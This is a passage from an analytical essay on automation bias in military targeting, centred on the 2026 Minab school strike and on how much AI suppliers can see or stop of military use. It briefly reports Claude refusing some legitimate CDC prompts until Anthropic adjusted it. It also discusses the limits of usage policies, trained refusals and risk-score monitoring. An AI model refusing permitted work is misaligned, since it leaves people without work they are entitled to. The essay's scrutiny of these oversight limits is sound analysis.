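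The second shootdown happened even though commanders had added a check. According to Hawley, they left the software in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that there would be a second look before anyone fired. When interference between radars produced a false missile on the screen, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the first launcher to become ready fired, and its interceptor shot down the F/A-18.

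An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what they had learned in training and from their commanders. He had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the Defense Science Board reached the same conclusion about training.

After the second accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Many ballistic missiles would have landed before a crew could get permission, but fortunately Iraq fired no more of them at the crews. Within about two weeks, the American military had gone from trusting Patriot too much to barely letting crews fire it, although neither the machine nor the crews had changed.

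### How routine moves away from the rules

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar of organisations, described a slower way for safeguards to disappear. He called it practical drift, in which local routine gradually departs from written procedure. In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), he examined an accident over northern Iraq in April 1994, when two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed 26 people while a US radar aircraft was monitoring the area.

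Planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit's safety depends on what the others do. On most days the units hardly affect one another, and some of the rules seem to waste time. Each unit develops habits that suit its own work. Nothing goes wrong, so newcomers learn the habits as the normal way to do the job. But each unit still expects the others to follow the written rules, and one day its safety depends on that. In Iraq, orders required fighters to search the area before other aircraft entered it, but helicopter crews had long been flying in first. The F-15 pilots expected to be the first aircraft there, and they mistook the helicopters they found for Iraqi ones.

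In the warehouse example from earlier, the rules might require an analyst to open the original satellite image before she nominates a building. If the software's labels prove right for six months, she may stop opening images of sites that look obvious. The lawyer, who doesn't know this, treats her nomination as proof that someone has looked at the image. The analyst may assume that a later check will catch any mistake, as some American staff reportedly expected Maven to catch errors before the strike on the school in Minab. Given six months of correct labels, both are acting sensibly.

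Patriot's history is a little different. Hawley writes that developers and users "edged into" the situation of 2003, but the crews were still following their training, because the training itself had changed. In Gaza, too, the army reportedly relaxed its own rule for confirming Lavender's predictions. An inspector who compared daily practice with the rules would notice the analyst's unopened images, but might have found nothing wrong at a Patriot battery.

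Snook's idea is easier to apply after an accident than before one. People in most workplaces depart from written rules, often because the rules are bad, and usually nobody gets hurt. To show that drift makes accidents more likely, a researcher would also have to study units that drifted as far without an accident.

### Ten aircraft and an adviser

Experiments can show how often people follow bad advice, because the researchers know when the advice is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as wing and tail shape. They had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, with either ten or seven seconds to answer.

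In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and couldn't change their answer.

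Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time when they could. They switched most often for a human if the adviser was well tested, but more for the AI if testing was incomplete. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least AI background switched after 20 percent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25 percent for people with more background and 16 percent for those with the most. They explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

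The results show that background affects how much people rely on AI, but they don't clearly show when people rely on it too much. Advice was as likely to be wrong as right, so someone who switched less often avoided some bad advice but also missed some good advice. The fall to 16 percent could reflect better judgement or stubbornness. Participants also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct practice rounds out of five, when random guessing would average 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing can reasonably accept a recommendation from a well-tested system.

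### West Point cadets and the public

Military training might make people more cautious about such advice or more obedient to it. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
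| Changed answer, according to the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer, according to the main text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

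The paper contains two sets of overall switching rates that don't match, but in both, cadets switched much less often than the public. The last row is the best measure of automation bias because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. It also adjusts for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and performance in the practice rounds. Cadets followed the wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

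Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. This didn't help the cadets in the experiment, since the advice was random either way, but it would be a useful habit in a real headquarters if officers got honest information about the testing.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine rounds, there should be about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592, so they seem to include nearly all of these rounds, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who were right at the start, received correct advice and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The comparison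 therefore can't show that people are more inclined to distrust machines than to trust them too much.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Training is a plausible explanation, since they knew more about AI and their college teaches it, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. In their statistical model, AI background didn't predict who would follow bad advice. The cadets may also have been harder to sway before they enrolled, because West Point selects its students.

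The samples also differ in timing. The public took the survey in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT made AI a common subject of conversation, and the cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited finished it, for a tiny amount of course credit, and none was yet an officer. Surveys of American military personnel by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found people who trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how to use it. Those surveys measured attitudes, and an officer with cautious opinions may still accept a machine's label when tired.

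### Accountability, haste and reliable machines

The aircraft experiments measured errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. People also make errors of omission, when they miss something because the machine didn't point it out. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid responded correctly to only 59 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without one responded correctly to 97 percent of those events. In targeting, an officer would make this kind of error by assuming there is no school nearby because the software hasn't marked one.

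Making people answer for their decisions can reduce errors. In a follow-up study, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), the same three psychologists told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of both kinds. Making students answer for other parts of the task didn't have this effect. An officer who has to explain only why he struck so few targets probably won't check more carefully as a result.

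Results for professionals are less clear. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and others, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made little difference. But pilots who felt personally responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The sample was small, and conscientious pilots may simply be better at checking.

The evidence on time pressure is weaker than one might expect. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched about three percentage points more often, but those rounds combined shorter time limits with hidden parts of the aircraft, so either might have caused the increase. Patriot crews had only seconds, but they had also spent years learning to trust the system. People with plenty of time can also trust a machine too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting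 software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, even though the people in charge had years to question why so many of them appeared to be stealing.

A machine that is nearly always right can be harder to check than one that often fails, because people who never find a mistake have little reason to keep looking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

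Better software still usually reduces the number of mistakes that get through if the number of targets stays the same. Suppose a headquarters handles 100 targets a day, its software gets ten of them wrong, and its reviewers catch eight of the ten, so two wrong targets reach the pilots. If new software gets only one in 100 wrong, at most one reaches the pilots, even if the reviewers stop checking altogether. But if the commander responds by raising the number of targets to 1,000 a day, the software again makes ten mistakes. Reviewers who have grown used to accurate labels might now catch only two of them, and eight wrong targets would reach the pilots every day, four times as many as before.

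Language models may add a difficulty because they can give reasons for their advice. An adviser in the aircraft experiments said only "friendly" or "enemy", but a language model can write a paragraph about why a warehouse is probably a missile store. A reviewer could use those reasons to find any mistake. But Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

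Experts in other fields also struggle when a machine misleads them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests in healthcare and elsewhere in which AI advice made people perform slightly better in some cases and much worse in others. The writers are promoting their own test method, and findings from hospital staff may not apply to targeting officers. Still, the results suggest that an average can hide the cases that matter most, since good advice in 95 easy cases may outweigh disastrous advice in five hard ones.

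### What a survey leaves out

Each cadet in the experiment judged ten aircraft in about 12 minutes. The cadets were in no danger, and nobody would die if they made a mistake. They had no backlog of aircraft to identify, and no commander was comparing their output with another unit's. They could not ask colleagues for help, or hear three colleagues agree on the same mistake, as Rogers did. The results therefore can't show whether cadets would keep their advantage under stress, or whether a commander could remove it by asking for more targets.

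The experiment also made independent thought easier than many workplaces do. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who opens a ranked list of targets sees the machine's answer first and may never form her own view. Participants could also check the advice against the picture in front of them, while a commander who reads a short brief usually can't see the evidence behind it. These differences suggest that automation bias could be more common in a headquarters than in the experiment.

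Other differences could work in the opposite direction. A trained analyst knows far more about missile sites than a cadet knows about pictures of unfamiliar wings. She also has a reason to care and may have days to check. Wood and colleagues warn that criticism of one military system may not apply to another, and the same caution applies to lessons from experiments and accidents. Air-defence crews have seconds to act on a single moving object, while most decision support for planned strikes allows more time.

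The adviser in the experiment was also wrong unrealistically often, half the time. Participants got no feedback in the real rounds, so they could not get used to a reliable machine, as Patriot crews had over years. The survey measured people's first reaction to advice from an unfamiliar source, which may be a poor guide to how they treat a system that has been right every day since they joined the unit.

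Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an officer may follow bad advice because her procedures require it, which would be her superiors' failure rather than her own bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Researchers could give every team the same software with the same hidden errors, order some teams to trust it, reward others for speed, and make the rest justify each decision. Any difference in the number of errors caught would then come from the orders and rewards.

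## What led to the strike on the school in Minab?

Orders, rewards, software and habit all influence decisions in a working headquarters at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a mistake. The best-documented American case from the Iran war is the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

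The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its findings by late September 2026. Most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters, and some of them may have been protecting their own agency. Bloomberg published the fullest account of the investigation in September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account for a partisan newsletter. Its headline overstates the findings, because the investigators listed flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts as well as too much reliance on AI.

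### The morning of the strike

The news agency AP reconstructed the morning from video, satellite images and interviews. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father fetched his ten-year-old son, set off for a supermarket, and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

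The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and weapons hit at least five buildings there. Video and missile fragments point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. AP could not establish how many hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three did, and that the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first, which the second then hit. Erfan reports that two missiles hit the school and its grounds. A cruise missile usually flies to coordinates that its crew set before launch, so there is no pilot overhead who might notice signs of a school, such as a playground.

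Counts of the dead also differ. According to AP, Airwars has identified 157 victims, of whom 123 were children, none older than 13, and 34 were adults, 26 of them school staff. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168, which AP treats as the total. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes to state media a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. Iranian authorities gave The New York Times a figure of at least 175, which Human Rights Watch (2026) repeats, and an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) gives at least 165. Airwars' count is the best supported because it identifies victims by name. If its range is right, at most 11 of the dead remain unidentified, so the figure of 168 children is too high.

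### A label that nobody corrected

The school building was part of the naval base until a fence separated them some time between 2013 and 2016. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint from The New York Times, reports that later satellite images showed no watchtowers and three public entrances. A sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, still labelled the building as a military target in the data it sent to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used that data to produce the coordinates for the strike.

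The agency's main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times report, adds that an automated replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and Congress's audit office criticised the system in 2020. Several reviewers looked at the Minab building over the years, but none updated its entry.

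The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, suggests how this could happen. A database may list a whole base under one number, with a separate aim point for each building. A reviewer can then correctly confirm that the compound is a naval base without checking the building in the corner. This is a guess about Minab, but it fits the reported facts.

A correct label would almost certainly have prevented the strike, because schools belong on the no-strike list and lawyers would have removed the building from the target list. But any list compiled over decades will contain some outdated entries. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners, who were not using AI, had relied on an outdated map. A headquarters has to assume that some of its labels are wrong and find them before it orders a strike.

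### The analyst's note of 2019

In 2019 one intelligence analyst recorded the changes at the site in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link, so the people choosing targets would not have seen the note unless they had known to look for it.

The Bloomberg and Los Angeles Times accounts of the note may come from the same reporting, since the DIA's reply in the latter was addressed to Bloomberg. AP provides some separate support, citing a US official who said that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the people who developed the targets did not know this. The accounts differ on whether the analyst identified the building as a school or only listed physical changes, such as new walls and a sports pitch. The difference matters because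 someone reading only a list of changes would still have to work out what the building was.

If the tool had fed into the target database, the strike would probably not have happened. Almost seven years passed between the analyst's note and the strike, and only one person with the authority to change the entry needed to read the note in that time. But a connection wouldn't have guaranteed a correction, because someone would still have had to accept the analyst's judgement and change the label by hand, and earlier reviewers had left the entry alone.

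### Warnings that the intelligence was old

Commanders apparently knew that much of their information about Iran was out of date. Cohen recounts an earlier CNN report that senior commanders bypassed warnings about this in important databases and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets.

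Heeding them would probably have stopped the strike. Because buildings don't move, Central Command could have taken any building with an old record off the first day's list and struck it later, after someone had checked a new image. Waiting would have lost some surprise, because the Guard could have moved ships, weapons and people out of the base. That is a real military disadvantage, but it hardly applies to a building that had not been part of the base for a decade.

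It would help to know how many of the 1,000 entries carried a warning. If 20 did, commanders ignored a clear signal about those 20. If 800 did, the warnings did little to distinguish the Minab entry from the others, and officers may have stopped reading an alert they saw on most of their targets. In that case, the commanders' mistake was to start a campaign of this size with a list in such poor condition.

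The warnings could also affect who is held responsible. According to Just Security, a war crimes case against commanders was unlikely to succeed unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The warnings CNN describes were about the age of the intelligence, and there is no public evidence that anyone told a commander about a school.

### Vetting that a commander may skip

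American doctrine lets a headquarters choose whether to have another agency vet its target data, and it is unclear whether Central Command asked for vetting here. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Just Security interprets the doctrine more strictly, as requiring target data to be current and officers to examine intelligence from all sources. These requirements are compatible with optional vetting, since a headquarters can be required to keep its data current without having to ask another agency to confirm it.

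People at Central Command would have looked at the target shortly before the strike in any case. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a review of deliberate targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But reviewers who didn't compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser who called in thousands of air strikes in the military, told The Intercept (2026) that working from outdated images was common, and that an image and a first report are only the start of identifying a target.

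Vetting would have helped only if the vetters had looked at evidence beyond the label, and the DIA, an obvious agency to ask, had supplied that label. If a target has to pass four independent checks, each of which catches a wrong label half the time, only one wrong label in 16 gets through. If all four checks rely on the same database, the last three add nothing and one in two gets through. On a list with 10 wrong labels, there is about an even chance that at least one gets past the independent checks, while several would almost certainly get past checks that share a database.

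Vetting might therefore have stopped the strike, but correcting the label would have been more likely to. The most likely way for vetting to succeed was for one of the agencies to search the tool that held the 2019 note. There were also few people to do such work. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

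### More than 1,000 targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day and had hit 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is an average of about 460 a day. They then averaged about 290 a day until the total reached 13,000. An Airwars analysis cited by AP found that the United States and Israel struck more sites in the opening days than either had at the start of its other recent campaigns, including the one in Gaza.

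A "target" in these figures may not be a separate place. Admiral Cooper said in May that his forces had used 13,629 munitions, barely more than one for each of the 13,000 targets. If both figures cover the same weeks, staff probably counted each aim point as a target, so a base with five buildings would count as five targets. Far fewer than 13,000 places would then have needed checking.

According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the order for a large assault came in the last days of February and left staff far less time than in past conflicts to settle the final target list. Maven reduced hours of work on the proposed targets to minutes. General Caine's description of months or years of planning could still be accurate if planners compiled the lists over that time and rushed only the final selection. Seven weeks earlier, Hegseth had ordered the department to treat cycle time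 as decisive, but nobody has shown that his memorandum affected the timetable.

The rush doesn't fully explain the missing check. Suppose it takes five minutes to open a recent image of a target and look it up on a public map. Nine people could check a thousand targets in one ten-hour day. Even if each target had five buildings to check separately, 42 people could finish in a day. The school was also easy to find. It had been online for years, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. If such a check had been someone's job, Central Command could have made time for it even in the final days.

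A slower campaign might have saved most of the children even without a correction. Iran closed its schools at 10:15 that morning. If the target list had been shorter, with the base lower on it, and American ships had fired at the base a day later, the missiles would probably have hit an almost empty school.

### Cuts to the staff who protect civilians

The department had meanwhile removed most of the people responsible for taking schools into account. Three figures for these removals are in circulation, each covering a different group.

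| Group | Staff before the cuts | Staff after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian-harm staff across the whole department | Fewer than 200, if the reported cut of about 90 percent is right | Fewer than 20 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 in January 2025 | 9 by the end of 2025 |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | 10 | 1 |

The first row comes from Erfan's summary of Bloomberg and the other two from The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. The groups presumably overlap, so the numbers shouldn't be added. Congress required the Pentagon to set up the center to give commands expertise in avoiding civilian harm. Bryant, its chief of harm assessments until the cuts, told AP that the cuts ended the center's work on updating the no-strike lists, which people in the Pentagon already knew were out of date.

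No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality, but the evidence does not support a claim that strong. The label had been wrong for about a decade, under four administrations, and the center opened only in 2023. Nobody has said that its staff had reached Minab in their work on the no-strike list or were about to.

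With the full staff in place, somebody would have been more likely to check the site, but the strike could still have gone ahead. Ten people at Central Command with only one ten-hour day to check 1,000 targets would have had six minutes for each. With months to prepare, they could have checked the targets far more thoroughly. Commanders would also have had to act on their findings. A defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center, and that the center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes from the 2025 campaign in Yemen.

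The center has also tried to replace some of the lost labour with software. In an Army exercise, its prototype AI assistant cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 percent. At that rate, one person could do the assessments of about 33, which in theory would more than make up for the cut from ten to one. But The Intercept gives no figures for accuracy, and there is no report that Central Command had the assistant in February. An assistant that relied on the old label would also have assessed Minab incorrectly.

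### The inspector general's findings

The Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG, 2026) examined the whole programme in a report of 13 May. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by September 2025. In February 2025 the inspectors considered six or seven objectives mostly complete (their report gives both numbers) and the others partly complete. By the deadline, none was fully complete. The committee in charge had stopped meeting, the Army had stopped paying for a database of civilian harm, and many staff had left or moved to other jobs.

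The commands began to pull back from the programme even though Hegseth had not announced a decision to end it. Two senior officials proposed large reductions in February 2025, and he had still not ruled on them by April 2026. One command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025, and an official at another saw no point in spending money on something that might soon change. Commands that expected their superiors to end the work had good reason to stop doing it early.

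The inspectors finished their fieldwork five months before the strike, so they did not examine it, but two of their findings are relevant. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, which challenge a plan from outside, partly to prevent mistaken identifications, but it then stopped funding the instructors. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, had also never set a standard for how confident officers must be in the intelligence before they treat a target as positively identified. It replied that the plan had not asked for one. Without a common standard, one command might accept a ten-year-old label that another would send back.

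Some of the weaknesses existed before the cuts. The committee took until December 2024 to say which office was responsible for each action, hiring was slow, and testers found the harm database unusable before the Army stopped paying for it. The database would not have prevented the strike, because it was meant to record harm that had already happened. Without it, Central Command finds it harder to learn from its mistakes. Cooper said in May that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties in the whole campaign.

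The inspectors concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department already met the legal requirements and refused to draw up a plan to meet them. Others think the inspectors were too mild. Bryant called the report a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026). A second analysis from Just Security concludes that the Pentagon is breaking both its policy and the law, and mentions concerns about the new inspector general's independence from the Trump administration.

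### What staff expected of Maven

Some people at Central Command expected the Maven software to flag outdated or inconsistent entries in the basic intelligence on possible targets, according to Erfan and to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a digest by the Chinese state broadcaster. Maven did not flag Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

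This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which commanders did receive warnings about old data. Perhaps the alerts appeared in one system while the staff who trusted Maven worked in another, or the commanders saw the alerts but the people finalising the list did not. In either case, each group could have believed that someone or something else had dealt with the old data. If neither happened, one of the two accounts must be wrong.

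Albergotti's sources gave a rival explanation in March, six months before Bloomberg's report. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists over many years. They said those people either missed the changes in the images and the public information about the school, or failed to record this in the database. They thought AI would have been less likely to make this error, and said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, not known, fixed ones such as a naval base. Klare quotes a similar explanation that officials gave The New York Times, "human error in wartime".

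People seem to have made the original error, but software may have passed it on. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, and Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated list that nobody had supervised adequately. These reports are compatible with Albergotti's if the software built its list from entries that people had written long before. Officers could then easily have mistaken an old entry on a new list for recent intelligence. Just Security similarly warns that AI may have "laundered" the mistake by giving it a false air of analytical confidence.

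Albergotti is probably right that AI could have caught the mistake. Software can compare an image from 2012 with one from 2026 and mark a new fence and a painted pitch, or look up every target on a public map. But in the practice he describes, reviewers request a comparison when they notice something odd. Nobody would have requested one for a site that looked ordinary to people with outdated information. To catch such an error, a headquarters would have to run the comparison on every target before people review it.

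After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and, in the company's words, "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". This suggests that the check was technically possible and that the staff had merely expected it too soon. It doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, because a company can add a feature that nobody had ordered before.

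If those staff had known that Maven would not check the data, some of them might have checked it themselves, but they would have needed time and a superior who wanted the answer. Maven might have flagged the school if it had already had the new functions and either a recent image or access to the 2019 note. But commanders who had bypassed one set of warnings for expediency could have bypassed another. The misplaced trust in Maven is therefore among the least likely of the reported causes to have decided the outcome by itself.

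### The investigation

CCTV reported that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump blamed Iran. Lowell traces this, in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, to an early CIA assessment that the missile might be Iranian, which officials dismissed almost at once.

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's usual damage assessment had pointed to an American strike. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all available images and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such an important strike. One of them linked this to events in 2025, when a similar DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job,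 which would have given analysts good reason not to volunteer for the Minab review.

A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying the case needed investigators who had played no part in the strike. This is reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the faulty label. But one of Cohen's sources pointed out that the agency's analysts could have worked on the images while an outsider conducted the interviews.

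The outsider, a general whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted a report to Central Command in April. The command kept it and let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although its forces were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the information. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

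In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 24 July, Senator Kaine's office (2026) sent Hegseth a letter asking about the school's place on lists of "verified targets". Trump had told Fox News that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said that the incident was still under investigation. Until the Pentagon publishes the report, outsiders cannot check whether Central Command asked for vetting, or how many other entries on its target lists were as old as the one for Minab.

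## How much control do AI suppliers have over military use?

Several companies contribute to the list of targets that an officer reads, and each knows only part of how the list was produced. Palantir relied on this division of labour when it denied responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike.

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) divides the people involved into developers, who build an AI system, users, who act on its output, and integrators, who fit it into an existing organisation. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but the same division applies to Maven. Anthropic trained Claude, Palantir connected it to military data and displays, and officers typed the requests and read the answers.

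Suppose an officer asks for likely missile stores near a town. The integrator has already chosen which records the software fetches, what instructions it adds, and whether the model receives the date of each record. Without the dates, even an excellent model can't detect that the entry for a warehouse is ten years old. The developer won't know that the dates are missing, and the officer may assume that the model has checked them.

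Müller and colleagues argue that people tend to blame accidents on "design faults" or "user error" because they overlook integrators. A mathematically sound cipher can still fail because nobody has taught its users good habits. Müller and colleagues give the example of the Japanese navy, which in 1942 kept reusing codewords for places and so helped American codebreakers identify Midway as its next target.

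### What a supplier can see and stop

The best public evidence about a classified network comes from Judge Rita Lin's ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Many of the technical details come from an Anthropic executive, who has a stake in the case, but the government didn't rebut them. They concern Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users that the Pentagon began using in March 2025. The row on engineers applies more to integrators than to Anthropic, which only provides the model.

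| Means of influence | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | What the customer or integrator tells it | Future sales, or a breach if it learns of one and a court agrees |
| Usage policy | No prompts or answers | No individual request |
| Refusals trained into the model | Neither the request nor the refusal | Requests that the model recognises as forbidden |
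| Monitoring | No prompts or risk scores | Nothing, because the monitor can't intervene |
| Engineers beside units | How people work, within the limits of security clearances | Faults that the customer agrees to fix |
| New versions | Feedback that the Pentagon chooses to give | Behaviour in the next version, but not in the installed one |

A usage policy is a list of permitted and forbidden uses that customers accept by contract. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. It had to rely on customers to comply, and could object to a breach only if somebody told it about one.

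The obvious way for a supplier to find out how the military uses its model is to ask the integrator. An Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software vendors about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes at length from a later appeals ruling, reports that press accounts in the case named the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but officials still cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Their reaction will discourage other suppliers from asking.

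A model's trained refusals work even when the supplier cannot see how the model is being used. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has stopped Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it to follow broader principles. The court said such restrictions had blocked government users more than once. In one 2025 incident, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

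An AI model can refuse a use only if it can recognise that use from the request. If an officer asks it to rank forty buildings by their importance to a missile force, the request looks the same whether a lawyer will spend a day reviewing the list or another program will send the coordinates straight to a drone. A model that refused whenever it couldn't tell how the list would be used would also be useless to a headquarters that reviews such lists carefully.

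The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic can't read. The scores might help the Pentagon find misuse by its own staff if someone there reviews them.

Engineers who work alongside soldiers can see more of how the software is used. Probasco watched company engineers sit beside soldiers during an exercise with Maven. An engineer in that position might notice that officers approve targets without opening the images, and suggest that the software display the newest image first. But she may not be free to discuss this with colleagues who lack a clearance, and her employer wants the officers she is criticising to renew the contract.

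A developer probably has the most influence when it releases a new version of its model. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before they approve it. Such tests reveal common faults more easily than rare ones. Suppose a new version has a fault, possibly accidental, that makes it mishandle one in every 1,000 requests about protected buildings. Testers who try 500 such requests have about a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and they need to try about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance.

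### The dispute over lawful use

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

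Hegseth then extended the demand to every supplier. His January 2026 memorandum gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. He also told them to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

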